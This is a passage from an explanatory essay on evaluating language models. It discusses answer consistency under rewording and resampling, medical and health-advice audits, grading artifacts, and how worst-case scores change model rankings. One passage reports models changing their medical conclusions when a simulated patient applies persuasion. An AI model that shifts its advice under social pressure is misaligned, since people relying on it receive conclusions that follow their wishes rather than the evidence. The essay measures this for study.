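An experiment with somewhat newer models shows how misleading a test of wording can be unless each wording is also resampled. In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), Yun, Kapoor and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials. They asked about the treatment in a hopeful or a doubtful form, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model recorded whether each reply described the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment.

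Two replies to the same hopeful question reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time. Replies to a hopeful and a doubtful version of the question agreed 72.0% of the time. The change of framing therefore added about four percentage points to a disagreement rate that was already about 24%. Some of that 24% may come from the grader, which had to sort nuanced paragraphs into four categories.

The gap was wider in conversations of four messages, where agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%. In these, the simulated patient later mentioned a friend's good or bad experience, then announced a decision to take or avoid the treatment. This adds persuasion to the rewording, and a model that changes its answer under persuasion has a different fault from one that changes it because of a synonym.

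Yun and colleagues also measured how similar the replies' text was, using the kind of embedding score that made the bird-flu answers look consistent. Changing the framing lowered the similarity by only 0.01 to 0.03, so anyone relying on that score would have missed the effect on the conclusions.

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful set of strict medical paraphrases. The researchers had a model reword each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten prescribed ways, such as expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. The model had to leave every number, dose, negation and degree of severity unchanged. A rewrite passed if at least two of three programs found that it and the original implied each other. Of 2,000 rewrites, 1,776 passed, and a clinician rejected only 15 of those.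 This suggests that it is possible to produce many paraphrases that preserve a clinical question's meaning, at least for exam questions.

The models that answered them were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Extra medical training helped in some cases but did not reliably make a model's answers more stable under rewording. Changes in a model's confidence between wordings were only weakly related to changes in its answer. The paper's worst-case measure records whether any rewording changes an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so a model that is wrong in all eleven wordings counts as perfectly stable.

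None of these experiments covers legal or financial advice, where people often describe their situation in their own words and leave out facts that an adviser would ask for.

### Failures that belong to the test

Some reported effects of wording are much larger. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that changes that keep the meaning can lower scores on standard tests by as much as 21%. That is the maximum over many comparisons, so it is weak evidence of the typical effect. A more basic objection to such figures is that the marking may be at fault.

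Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, press this objection. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the surrounding instructions. Many evaluations mark answers mechanically. In multiple-choice tests, for instance, a program may compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options, without having the model write a reply. When Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, was marked this way on a set of science questions, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the 12 versions. When another model read Gemma-2's written replies and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

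*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) shows how an automatic grader can go wrong. Eight small models were asked to sort news items into four categories and reply in JSON, a format that other programs can read. With the original instructions, 98.6% of the replies from Qwen2.5-7B contained readable JSON. With one rewording, only 31.2% did. The model still mostly chose the same categories, so a program that accepted only well-formed replies would have wrongly reported a collapse in accuracy.

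The wording of the answer options matters too. When a program scores an option by the probability of its exact text, an unusual phrase lowers the model's score even if the model has learnt the fact. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, mention a question on minerals for which models gave "Streak test" a higher probability than a description of dragging the mineral across a tile. They trained English and Spanish models on translated versions of the same documents, so the models should have learnt the same things. On a general-knowledge test, the smallest pair's scores still differed by 2.7 points. The researchers then wrote several paraphrases of every option and scored each option by its most probable paraphrase, a method they call ParaEval, and the gap shrank to 0.5 points. They found similar effects in open models of 70 and 120 billion parameters.

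ParaEval is a fairer way to compare what two models know. But it rewords the answers instead of the questions, and it scores each option by its best phrasing. This resembles a best-of-n score, so ParaEval cannot show whether a person who chooses an unlucky phrasing will get good advice.

People who want advice read a written reply, so failures to match a format or an exact phrase don't matter to them, and an evaluator should discount results that depend on such matching. This objection partly applies to the study by Alkaeed and colleagues, because its models never wrote an answer; the researchers recorded which of five option letters had the highest probability. It applies much less to the study by Faghih and colleagues, where the models wrote free-form answers and the same graders applied the same criteria to every wording.

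Hua and colleagues also report evidence against the stronger form of their claim. They had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions of the instructions. For 73% of the questions, the result was the same every time. They present this as a sign that wording has little impact, which is fair for average accuracy. But for the other 27%, whether people marked the answer correct depended on the version, and that is a large share for a worst-case score. On graduate-level science, the hardest set, the share was 48%.

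Hua and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues both tested GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, so their results can be roughly compared. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions, while Faghih and colleagues changed the question. Correctness varied with the wording on 12% of questions in one study and 14% in the other. On mathematics the figures were further apart, at 32% and about 12% or less, though Hua and colleagues used only 50 questions per set. Better marking therefore removes the large swings in average scores, but individual answers still depend somewhat on wording.

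### When the advice should change

All of this assumes that rewording a question doesn't change the right answer, but even small edits can change it. To test plain language, Yun and colleagues simplified the terms in their medical questions and had a physician help review the results. One question, "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?", became "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" The new version omits the type of treatment and the type of womb cancer. In this experiment the trial summaries supplied the missing details, which may be why plain language made no measurable difference to agreement. Without those summaries, a chatbot would be answering a vaguer question, and a good reply might well differ.

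People also reveal who they are when they ask. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) studied this in an audit of advice on giving up smoking. Their paper has the same main title, *Same Question, Different Answers*, as the one by Faghih and colleagues. They wrote 12 self-descriptions, including a 16-year-old at high school, a 40-year-old office manager and a 40-year-old lung specialist who smokes in secret. They added each one to the start of four questions, such as "How do I quit smoking?", and sent every combination five times to six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3. A program searched the replies for seven kinds of fact, including nicotine replacement, prescription medicines and withdrawal symptoms.

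Every model named prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults, with gaps of 32 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its replies to teenagers and 88% of its replies to the 40-year-olds. Each of those percentages comes from 60 replies, so ordinary variation between resamples cannot explain a gap that large.

It is harder to say whether this is a fault. US regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues guidance on preventive care, does not recommend them for adolescents either, because evidence is lacking, not because it has found evidence of harm. A good reply to a 16-year-old could name the medicines and explain why they are not the first choice at that age. The program looked only for the names, so it could not distinguish such a reply from one that recommended the medicines. Requiring identical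 answers for all ages would penalise some models for following the guidance, but excusing every difference would overlook teenagers who were never told that the medicines exist.

In five of the six models, people who claimed expertise received fewer facts than novices did. Claude Sonnet gave novices an average of 4.2 of the seven kinds of fact and experts 2.7. This second pattern is harder to defend on clinical grounds, because the guidance is the same for a lung specialist who smokes as for an office manager who does. Perhaps the models left out the basics because an expert would already know them, as a human adviser might. The descriptions also differed in occupation and smoking history, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of claiming expertise.

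Yousefi and colleagues propose a "factual floor", a set of core facts that everyone should receive when relevant, while tone, vocabulary and detail can vary. They wrote one into a system prompt, the instructions an operator places before a user's message. The gap between age groups in naming prescription medicines then fell to ten points or less in every model. The models narrowed it mostly by naming these medicines far more often to teenagers, because the prompt made an exception for pregnancy but not for age. The researchers conclude that a proper floor would have to account for age.

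The pregnancy exception did work. US guidance does not recommend these medicines in pregnancy, yet without the prompt the models named them in 62 to 90% of their replies to a question about quitting while pregnant. With the prompt, none of the replies the researchers checked by hand recommended one, although five models still named the medicines to warn against them. The prompt also made Grok 4.3's replies to the other questions much shorter and less complete, covering 5.5 of the seven kinds of fact instead of 6.1.

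A floor of this kind is a better test than checking whether the replies are the same. For each version of a question, an expert can list what a sound reply must contain and must not recommend, and a grader can mark the reply against that list. Versions that call for the same advice share a list, while a version that mentions a pregnancy gets a different one. The worst score across versions then falls when a reply leaves out a fact the person needed, but a model isn't penalized for rightly adapting its advice. The grader has to understand the reply, because a search for drug names would give the same mark to recommending a drug and warning against it.

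## Whether the scores rank models differently

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, and for that purpose the ranking matters more than the scores. In theory, two models can change places when an evaluator scores them by their worst answers instead of their average, as models A and B did in the earlier three-model example. In published results, this rarely happens between models that differ widely in ability. Most swaps are between models with similar scores, and chance can often explain them.

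### Counting reversals

Seven models make 21 pairs. A pair reverses if the model that leads on one score trails on the other. Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, turns the number of reversals into a figure between −1 and 1. When no models tie, it equals

1 − 2 × (reversed pairs / all pairs)

It is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if half the pairs of models switch places, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

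Tau depends on which models the evaluator includes. Five strong models make ten pairs, and if five of those pairs reverse, tau is 0. Adding five weak models that always come last and in the same order raises tau to 0.78, although the order of the strong models is as uncertain as before.

If the gaps between two models are within sampling error, a reversal in their ranking may be due to chance. When two models each answer a separate set of 400 questions and get about 75% right, the gap between them has a standard error of about three points. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces that error. A model that leads another by one point on the average and trails it by one point on the worst case may be equal to it on both.

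Repeating a test can change the order of the models even when the scoring method stays the same. *When Elo Lies* (2026) uses chess-style ratings to compare models that attempted eight programming contests three times. MiniMax-M2's average rating fell from 1832 in the first run to 1483 in the third, on identical problems, while DeepSeek v3.1's rose from 1365 to 1580. MiniMax-M2 therefore went from 467 points ahead of DeepSeek v3.1 to 97 behind. Kimi K2 stayed between 1919 and 1948, ahead of both throughout.

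The choice of questions can also change how models rank. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models by how reproducibly they inferred the structure of a prompt, then redrew the set of prompts many times and ranked the models again. The two lowest-ranked models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the redrawn sets. The top two kept theirs in 68%, and the middle four in 27 to 48%.

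Graders add a smaller amount of noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), model judges graded the same answers from ten models ten times. The average tau between two rankings by the same judge was between 0.90 and 0.98, depending on the judge, which means that about two or fewer of the 45 pairs were reversed. The top model never changed, but one pair in the middle swapped in four of the ten re-runs. Two different scores whose rankings have a tau of 0.9 therefore disagree no more than two rankings by one noisy judge of the same answers can.

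### The worst of eleven wordings

None of the studies below reports how many pairs of models switch order when ranked by a worst-case score instead of an ordinary one. The counts here come from comparing the scores in their published tables.

RobustAlpacaEval, a set of paraphrased everyday requests, has the highest proportion of reversals. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 write the paraphrases, then revised them by hand. The scores are estimated win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

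| Model | Original wording | Average of eleven | Worst of eleven | Rank by original | Rank by worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 32.2% | 29.2% | 9.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6% | 31.0% | 8.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 27.5% | 24.0% | 4.8% | 3 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 25.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% | 4 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 21.8% | 4.2% | 5 | 7 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5% | 20.0% | 5.4% | 6 | 3 |
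| Gemma-1.1-2B | 16.3% | 15.3% | 4.4% | 7 | 6 |

Five of the 21 pairs of models switch order between the original and the worst wording, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.52. ChatGPT rises from sixth to third, and Mistral-7B falls from fifth to last. Six pairs switch order between the average and the worst wording.

All five reversals between the original and worst wordings are among the lower five models, whose worst scores lie between 4.2% and 5.4%. These models form ten pairs, so half the pairs reverse, as would happen on average if the order were random. Neither of the top two models changes places with any of the lower five. The results are therefore good evidence that the top two models are better in the worst case, but almost no evidence about the order of the rest.

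ChatGPT also rises partly because the original wording happened to put it at a disadvantage. Its average score across wordings was higher than its score on the original, while Llama-2-7B's average was six points lower. Three pairs of models switch order when ranked by the average instead of the original wording, without any worst-case scoring.

The models rarely shared a worst wording, so an evaluator could not save effort by finding the worst wording of each request once and testing every model on it. Cao and colleagues ranked the wordings of each request by each model's score and measured the agreement between models with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. W was 0.24 across all seven models, 0.44 across the three Llama models and 0.55 across the two Gemma models. The researchers describe the agreement within families as moderate.

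That description is too generous, because W is higher by chance when there are fewer models. Random rankings give an average W of 0.5 for two models and only 0.14 for seven. An evaluator can convert W into the average correlation between pairs of models with

(kW − 1) / (k − 1)

where k is the number of models. The three figures then become 0.11, 0.16 and 0.10. Even models from the same family barely agreed on which wordings were bad, so a wording that one model handles badly may put it at a disadvantage that its competitors don't share.

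### Every wording right

The paraphrase experiment by Faghih and colleagues covers models with a wider range of ability and has far fewer reversals. They published TruthfulQA results for 19 settings, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. Only three of the 171 pairs change order when the settings are ranked by all-correct rate instead of accuracy on the original wording, a tau of 0.96.

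Two of those reversals involve GPT-4.1, which falls from second to fourth when models are ranked by all-correct rate. It got 76.3% of questions right in their original wording, compared with 76.1% and 72.9% for the 14- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models with reasoning. Its all-correct rate was 58.5%, compared with 64.8% and 61.5% for the Qwen models. The standard error of each gap is between three and four points, so neither GPT-4.1's lead on the original wording nor its deficit on the all-correct rate is clearly more than chance.

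The questions also differ between settings. GPT-4.1's scores cover 405 questions, but the scores for the two Qwen settings cover only 293 and 262. If the missing questions were harder than average, the Qwen models would look better than they are. A fair ranking would use only questions scored for every model.

Scoring by the majority across wordings also reverses three of the 171 pairs. Among the 13 settings without reasoning, the majority reverses two of 78 pairs and the all-correct rate reverses one. The worst-case score lowered every model's result much more than the majority did, but it didn't change the order more.

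On the other three sets of questions, the all-correct rate reverses the order of seven of 171 pairs for SimpleQA, seven of 190 for GSM8K and five of 190 for MATH-500. The two mathematics sets have more pairs because they include a twentieth setting, the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Across all four sets, about 3% of pairs reverse.

A few of these deserve more attention than the fall of GPT-4.1. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen 3 1.7B without reasoning solved 80.7% of the problems in their original wording and GPT-4o solved 79.2%, a gap well within error, so the two look equally good by ordinary accuracy. But GPT-4o's all-correct rate was 68.8%, compared with 52.6% for Qwen. That 16-point gap is nearly three times its standard error, and it would still be about 13 points if calculated from the paper's disagreement rates, which don't quite match its all-correct rates.

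On SimpleQA, GPT-4o scored 19.8% and GPT-4.1-mini scored 15.7%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o trailed on the all-correct rate, with 7.6% to GPT-4.1-mini's 8.4%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence supports saying that GPT-4o lost its lead on the all-correct rate, but not that GPT-4.1-mini was better.

### Repeating the same wording

The clearest case of a model that ranks higher because it is consistent comes from mathematics. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, collected 48 answers to each problem from 25 models. They estimated the chance that 16 answers would all be right and the chance that at least half would be, which is similar to a majority vote on right-or-wrong marks. They also scored one greedy answer to each problem, or the average of 20 answers if they couldn't set a model's temperature.

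| Model | Greedy answer right | At least half of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.1% | 55.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.8% | 41.9% | 22.2% |
| Mistral-Large | 41.6% | 39.4% | 32.9% |

Mistral-Large ranked 16th on greedy answers and seventh when all 16 answers had to be right. Its score fell so little because it usually got a given problem right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, like model B in the three-model example. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, it again overtook three models that had beaten it on greedy answers. It had no such advantage on 45 harder contest problems, but it solved only about 13% of those with a greedy answer, too few to tell whether the advantage extends to harder problems.

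Of the 300 possible pairs among the 25 models, 30 reverse order between the score for greedy answers and the score that requires all 16 sampled answers to be right. Some of those reversals come from how the answers were generated, not from the score. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output got 67.7% of problems right with greedy decoding, but with sampling it got at least half of its 16 answers right on 81.2% of problems, so it moves up the ranking when sampling replaces greedy decoding. Only 15 pairs reverse between the two scores that use the sampled answers, and eight of those involve Mistral-Large. Testing whether the score itself changes the order requires computing both scores from the same answers.

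Wang and colleagues put clinical questions to six models ten times each, and ranking the models by their worst answers instead of their average produces no clear reversals. With the study's 30 criteria weighted equally, the average scores are 0.88 for MedGPT, 0.76 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.72 for o3, 0.50 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, and 0.17 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 15 pairs of models, 13 keep the same order when scored on the worst of ten answers. The rounded worst-of-ten scores are too close to order the other two pairs, DeepSeek-R1 with o3 and Gemini with Qwen3.

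More recent models fit the same pattern. In the hospital-record audits by Chatrath and colleagues, one of ten pairs of models changes order when the score is the share of cases right in all three runs instead of the average of the runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.5 by half a point on the average but trailed it by 2.7 points on the share right in all three. With 148 cases, the first gap is less than one case and the second is four cases.

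### Why wide gaps survive

A model's all-correct rate is its ordinary accuracy multiplied by the fraction of that accuracy it keeps when every answer has to be right. Even if its answers never vary, a model with 40% accuracy overtakes one with 80% only if the stronger model keeps less than half of its accuracy. If the accuracies are 80% and 78%, the second model needs to keep a fraction only about 3% larger than the first model's. Mistral-Large kept 79% of its accuracy and Gemini 1.5 Pro kept 52%, a difference just big enough to cancel Gemini's large lead in ordinary accuracy.

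Such differences in consistency seem unlikely to upset many rankings among capable models, because the better models are usually also the more consistent ones. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, those with higher accuracy also chose the same option across wordings more often, with a correlation of 0.79. The all-correct rate therefore tends to widen the lead of the better large models.

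Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51. Some of the weakest kept choosing the same option however the question was worded, and were about as accurate as random guessing. Consistently wrong answers do not raise a model's all-correct rate.

The difficulty of the test also matters, because a strict score can help to separate models near the top of the scale but can make models near the bottom impossible to rank. On GSM8K, ten of the 20 settings that Faghih and colleagues tested scored between 94.0% and 95.9% on the original wording, and six of the seven reversals were among those ten. Their all-correct rates ranged from 66.9% to 74.2%, so requiring every answer to be right spread out models that ordinary accuracy could hardly separate, though some of that spread may come from faulty paraphrases. In RobustAlpacaEval, five models with original scores between 16% and 27% had worst-case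 scores within about one point of each other.

### When the order depends on the questions

Lunardi and colleagues also compared how models ranked on the original and paraphrased questions. They drew a random wording of each question, repeated this 1,000 times and took each model's median accuracy. Most models scored lower than on the original wording, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Yet tau between the two rankings was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so fewer than about one pair of models in 20 changed order.

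This evidence covers average accuracy, not the worst case. A high tau was also easier to achieve because the models ranged from near-random guessing to 87% average accuracy. The questions were multiple-choice. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers call for further checks on them.

Earlier work had found rankings less stable. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) cites *State of What Art?* (2024), by Mizrahi and colleagues, as an example of model rankings changing between equivalent instruction templates. The two results are compatible. When one template precedes every question, a template that suits a model badly can lower its score on the whole test. When each question gets its own random wording, the effects of good and bad wordings largely cancel out over thousands of questions. Random wording is closer to how people ask for advice,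 but even when the ranking is stable, a person whose wording suits the model badly can still get a worse answer.

Using different questions can change how models rank more than rewording the same questions does. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) had ten open models attempt 396 agent tasks three times each. The tasks ranged from those a person could finish in five minutes to those needing two hours or more. They ranked the models' capability by success rate on the shortest tasks and reliability by success rate on the longest, and concluded that the two rankings diverge substantially. Because both rankings use the same score on different tasks, the comparison doesn't test whether an average and a worst case rank models differently.

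In the main table, eight of the 45 pairs of models switch order between the shortest and longest tasks, and GLM-4.5 Air falls from first to fourth. It led on the shortest tasks by only one success, with 94 out of 99 against 93 for each of the next two models. In a second table, which appears to average all three attempts, it ranks fourth on both the shortest and longest tasks, and only four pairs switch order.

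One reversal is large in both tables. On the shortest tasks, Qwen3 30B led Mistral Small 3.2 by at most four points. On the longest, Mistral led by 21 points in one table and 30 in the other. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* describes a similar effect in a test of whether models follow formatting instructions, where one model can be better than another on hard questions but worse on easy ones. A ranking based on simple questions about common medicines may therefore not hold for patients who take ten medicines, whichever score the evaluator uses.

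### What anyone needs to re-rank models

Published rankings rarely contain enough information to check whether another score would order the models differently. According to *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026), leaderboards usually rank models by a single average score and don't show which differences the data support. Readers can't work out a worst-case ranking from those averages, because models with the same average can have very different all-correct rates.

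To re-rank models by any score, readers need the mark for every answer, the wording of the question that produced it, and a list of the questions the evaluator left out for each model. For a majority vote, they also need the answers themselves. With these records, they can resample the questions many times, compute the two scores being compared for every model, and count how often two models still swap places between one score and the other. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which studies tests of computer code, recommends resampling whole problems in this way.

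Lunardi and colleagues released their questions, paraphrases and model predictions, so anyone could rank their 34 models by the share of questions each got right in all six wordings. Wang and colleagues publish averages for each of their 30 criteria but give the worst-of-ten scores only in a graph and as rounded figures in the text, so two of their pairs remain undecided.

Providers withdrew four of Sarkar's eight models within ten weeks of the measurements, so the full comparison can no longer be repeated. Sarkar kept the raw outputs and recommends that evaluators publish theirs, along with the test date and a measure of how stable each rank is.

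Even a margin of error can mislead if the evaluator kept checking the ranking while collecting answers. Most methods for calculating a rank's margin of error assume that the evaluator fixed the number of answers in advance. An evaluator who stops as soon as a favoured model takes the lead will find more leads than exist. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* develops tests that remain valid however often the evaluator checks the results, which would suit a public leaderboard that changes every time a developer releases a model.

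## What happens to people who ask more than once

Someone who uses a chatbot for years gets many answers, mostly to different questions. Some people also repeat a question, to check the answer or because they dislike it. Whether the questions are different or repeated, the chance of getting a bad answer grows with the number of answers, but the harm depends on what the person does with those answers.

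### Many questions from one person

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* provides the fullest record of such use. The researchers paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for copies of their complete chat histories, from December 2022 to February 2026. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of the health replies from one to seven. The researchers gave each conversation the rating of its worst reply and called it high-risk if that rating was three or less.

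| Country | Health conversations that were high-risk | Users with at least one | Median health conversations per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 58.3% | 4 |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 51.6% | 6 |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 58.5% | 7 |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 61.7% | 5 |

The shares of users cover only the 754 people who had asked about health. They are much higher than the shares of conversations because most people had several conversations. If each conversation had a 22% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, a person with five would have a 71% chance of at least one high-risk conversation. The actual share for the four countries together is 57%. It is probably lower because many people had only a few conversations and because the risk was concentrated in certain subjects. Conversations about symptoms and existing conditions were high-risk 33 to 48% of the time, compared with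 8 to 12% for general health information.

This is a worst case over different questions, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have given a safer answer if the same person had asked again. It also depends on how much people use the chatbot. Someone with 20 health conversations is more likely to have had a high-risk one than someone with two, even if the model is equally safe for both.

The rate per conversation is a worst-case score, because one low-rated reply makes the whole conversation high-risk. If each reply has a 3% chance of a low rating, a conversation with four replies has an 11% chance of being high-risk, and one with eight has a 22% chance. This may help explain the study's surprising finding that the high-risk share rose with each generation of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. The researchers mention longer conversations as one possible reason. A rate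 per reply would show whether the replies themselves became less safe.

Mistaken ratings accumulate in the same way, first over replies and then over conversations. One of the researchers read 128 conversations rated high-risk and found a specific fault in every one, such as an unsafe dose or a failure to send the person to a doctor. This supports the high-risk ratings, although a clinician might have judged some of the conversations differently. It doesn't show how many dangerous replies Gemini missed. The ratings measure risk, not harm, because the histories don't record whether anyone followed the advice or what happened to them.

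### Two answers on one page

Some people get two answers from a single question. A Google results page may show both an AI Overview (a summary written by a language model) and a featured snippet (a passage taken from a web page). In April 2025, Hu, Baumann and colleagues submitted 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care to Google, and 322 of the results pages showed both (*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, 2025).

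The two answers were inconsistent on 32.3% of those pages, but only 1.8% of the pairs, or about six, contradicted each other on a yes-or-no point. In 18.7% the answers gave different numbers, and in 11.8% they differed in some other way, such as the age at which something becomes safe. The answers contradicted each other on 11.1% of yes-or-no questions, though the audit compared few of those, and gave conflicting numbers for 57.4% of "when" questions. People who read only the text that Google highlights would have seen an inconsistency on 40.7% of the pages.

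A model wrote only one of the two answers in each pair, so the pairs are not resamples. Hu and colleagues judged whether the answers agreed, not which one was right. But their results suggest that a person who compares two answers is more likely to find a different number or condition than an opposite verdict. Such differences are easier to overlook, and in a dose they can matter just as much.

### Four ways to use three answers

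Suppose someone asks in three fresh chats whether two medicines are safe together. Each answer is yes or no and has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. The person might act on the first answer or on the majority. Someone who wants permission might stop at the first yes, while a cautious person might avoid the combination if any answer is no. The table gives the chance that each approach leads to the right advice.

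| What the person does | If the combination is dangerous | If the combination is harmless | Score that predicts the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the first answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | Single-sample accuracy |
| Acts on the majority | 0.90 | 0.90 | Majority-vote accuracy |
| Asks up to three times for a yes | 0.51 | 0.99 | All-correct rate if dangerous, best-of-n if harmless |
| Acts on the most cautious answer | 0.99 | 0.51 | Best-of-n if dangerous, all-correct rate if harmless |

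If the combination is dangerous, the person who wants permission has a 49% chance of being told it is safe within three tries, because all three answers would have to be right to prevent that. The cautious person needs only one right answer and almost always gets it. If the combination is harmless, however, the cautious person has a 49% chance of avoiding it needlessly, which may mean going without a medicine they need.

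An all-correct rate computed over a mix of dangerous and harmless combinations therefore doesn't describe either person. To predict what happens to people who look for permission, an evaluator has to compute the rate separately for questions where the right answer is no. On those questions, the best-of-n score describes what happens to people who obey any warning.

People can also use the answers to decide whether to ask someone else. If a person asks twice and goes to a pharmacist whenever the answers differ, they have a 64% chance of acting on right advice, a 4% chance of acting on wrong advice and a 32% chance of going to the pharmacist. Asking a third time reduces the chance of acting on wrong advice to 0.8% but raises the chance of going to the pharmacist to 48%.

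### When agreement gives false reassurance

That strategy works when the answers are independent, because a wrong answer will often disagree with the others. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right and all three agree, they are right 98.5% of the time. But if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking again won't reveal the error.

In the earlier example, model A answers every question correctly 80% of the time, while model B is always right on 75% of questions and always wrong on the rest. B has the higher worst-of-three score, 0.75 against 0.51. But if people go to a pharmacist whenever three answers disagree, fewer than 1% of A's users act on wrong advice, compared with 25% of B's, though nearly half of A's users have to make the trip. A worst-of-n score gives zero whether all the answers are wrong or only some are, although only in the second case can disagreement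 warn the user.

Real models make many errors like B's, as the matching but wrong verdicts in the hospital-record audits by Chatrath and colleagues showed. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models grow, inconsistent errors become much rarer, while errors that a model repeats in every sample stay about as frequent or increase. A larger model may therefore be wrong less often, but a greater share of its remaining mistakes will recur when someone asks again.

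The same study found that different models often repeat different errors. Asking another company's model is therefore more likely to expose a mistake than asking the same model again, although two models can still share an error, especially a popular misconception.

### Asking again in the same chat

This arithmetic assumes that the answers are independent. That is a good approximation when each question starts a new conversation, but within one chat the second answer depends on the first.

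Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested how asking again affects short factual answers. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then asked it, in the same chat, to answer again briefly and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. It corrected none of its 81 wrong answers and got five wrong that it had first answered correctly. When the request was just "Again, briefly", it corrected four answers and got twelve wrong that had been right.

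When answers change so rarely, a person who asks twice in one chat and gets the same answer may feel reassured but learn almost nothing about whether it is right. If two answers are each right 80% of the time and are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If they have a correlation of 0.9, that figure is only 81%.

Tran also tried a fresh chat for the 81 questions that the model had got wrong twice, and the model corrected none of them. This is weaker evidence against fresh chats than it looks, because the experiment used greedy decoding, which should give the same answer to the same wording, while most chatbots sample their answers.

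Two other messages were more useful. When Tran allowed the model to decline if it was not confident, it declined on 94% of the questions it had got wrong twice and 62% of those it had got right twice. Assuming its remaining right answers did not change, about 90% of the answers it still gave were correct, but it answered only a quarter of the questions. Adding a sentence from a reference document helped most. In four models, this corrected 67 to 76% of persistent errors when the sentence contained the answer and at most 12% when it didn't.

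Repeating the question within a single message makes little difference. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) tested prompts that contained the same question one, three or five times. GPT-4o-mini, answering one set of questions from memory, scored 42%, 42% and 43%.

Long conversations also cause problems because people often add details as they go. A person may ask about two medicines, then mention a third and only later a kidney condition. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated conversations with incomplete instructions for 15 models. On average, the models performed more than a third worse than when they received the full instructions at once. Most of the loss was in reliability and the rest in ability, and models that took a wrong turn early did not recover.

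In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation, arguing that the models keep their ability but misread what the user wants. They report that a method aimed at this misunderstanding recovers much of the lost performance. Either way, someone who wants a useful second answer would do better to start a fresh chat and put every relevant detail in the first message.

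Even a new chat may not be independent of the last one, because some chatbots have a memory feature that carries details from old conversations into new ones. Two answers can then share the same misunderstanding. None of the experiments described here measures how much memory raises the agreement between answers. Turning it off makes the answers more independent, but each may then lack an important fact from an earlier conversation.

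The donated histories suggest how often such facts matter. The researchers had Gemini rate 5,657 health conversations again, this time with a summary of what the user had disclosed in earlier ones. Gemini changed its rating from low-risk to high-risk for about a quarter of the conversations it had first rated low-risk. Advice to fast may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. If that person asks in three fresh chats and never mentions the ulcer, all three answers may agree and be unsafe, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem.

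### Are you sure?

Many people check an answer by doubting it instead of repeating the question. This makes answers less dependent on the first one, but the change can go in either direction. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects when challenged, and k the share of right answers that it abandons. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, points out that the challenge raises accuracy only if

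a < c / (c + k)

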